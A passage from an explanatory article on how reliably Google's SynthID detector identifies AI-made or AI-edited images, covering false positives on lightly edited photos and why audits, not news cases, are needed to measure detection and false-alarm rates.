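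In that case the wording would be at fault, because a reader is likely to take "made or edited" to mean that the image is fake. Google's post on Reimagine adds that some edits may be too small for SynthID to label and detect, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background. So some lightly edited photographs may get the warning and others may not, depending on the size of the edit.

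Google's decision to update its detector suggests that at least part of the problem was on Google's side. An update could raise the threshold, retrain the detector or change how it reports small edits, and each would address a different fault. The photographer's original file, straight from the camera, can help narrow down the cause. If it also tests positive, no later edit can have caused the result, although AI processing inside the phone still might have.

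### From failures to error rates

Successful identifications and striking failures make news, but ordinary results seldom do. Fact-checkers don't report that a hoax picture has lost its watermark, because they never learn that it had one. The McConnell and Mahmood cases therefore show that detection can work after a picture has gone viral, but not how often it does. The five politicians' pictures also can't give a false-positive rate, because the number of genuine photographs that passed the check is unknown.

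Audits avoid this problem because the tester makes the files and counts every result. They can measure missed marks fairly well, since misses are common. If a detector finds the mark in 90 out of 100 reposted pictures, the true detection rate is probably between about 83% and 94%, provided the test pictures resemble the ones people share. That condition matters a lot, because in the Indicator audits a platform's result could change from complete success to complete failure depending on the generator used. Results can also go out of date within months, as they did for LinkedIn and Pinterest.

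False alarms are much harder to measure because they are rare. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculated that a test would need 3,688 unmarked pictures. If Google's daily limit were 100 files, an independent tester would need 37 days to check them all, and Google could update the detector before the test was finished.
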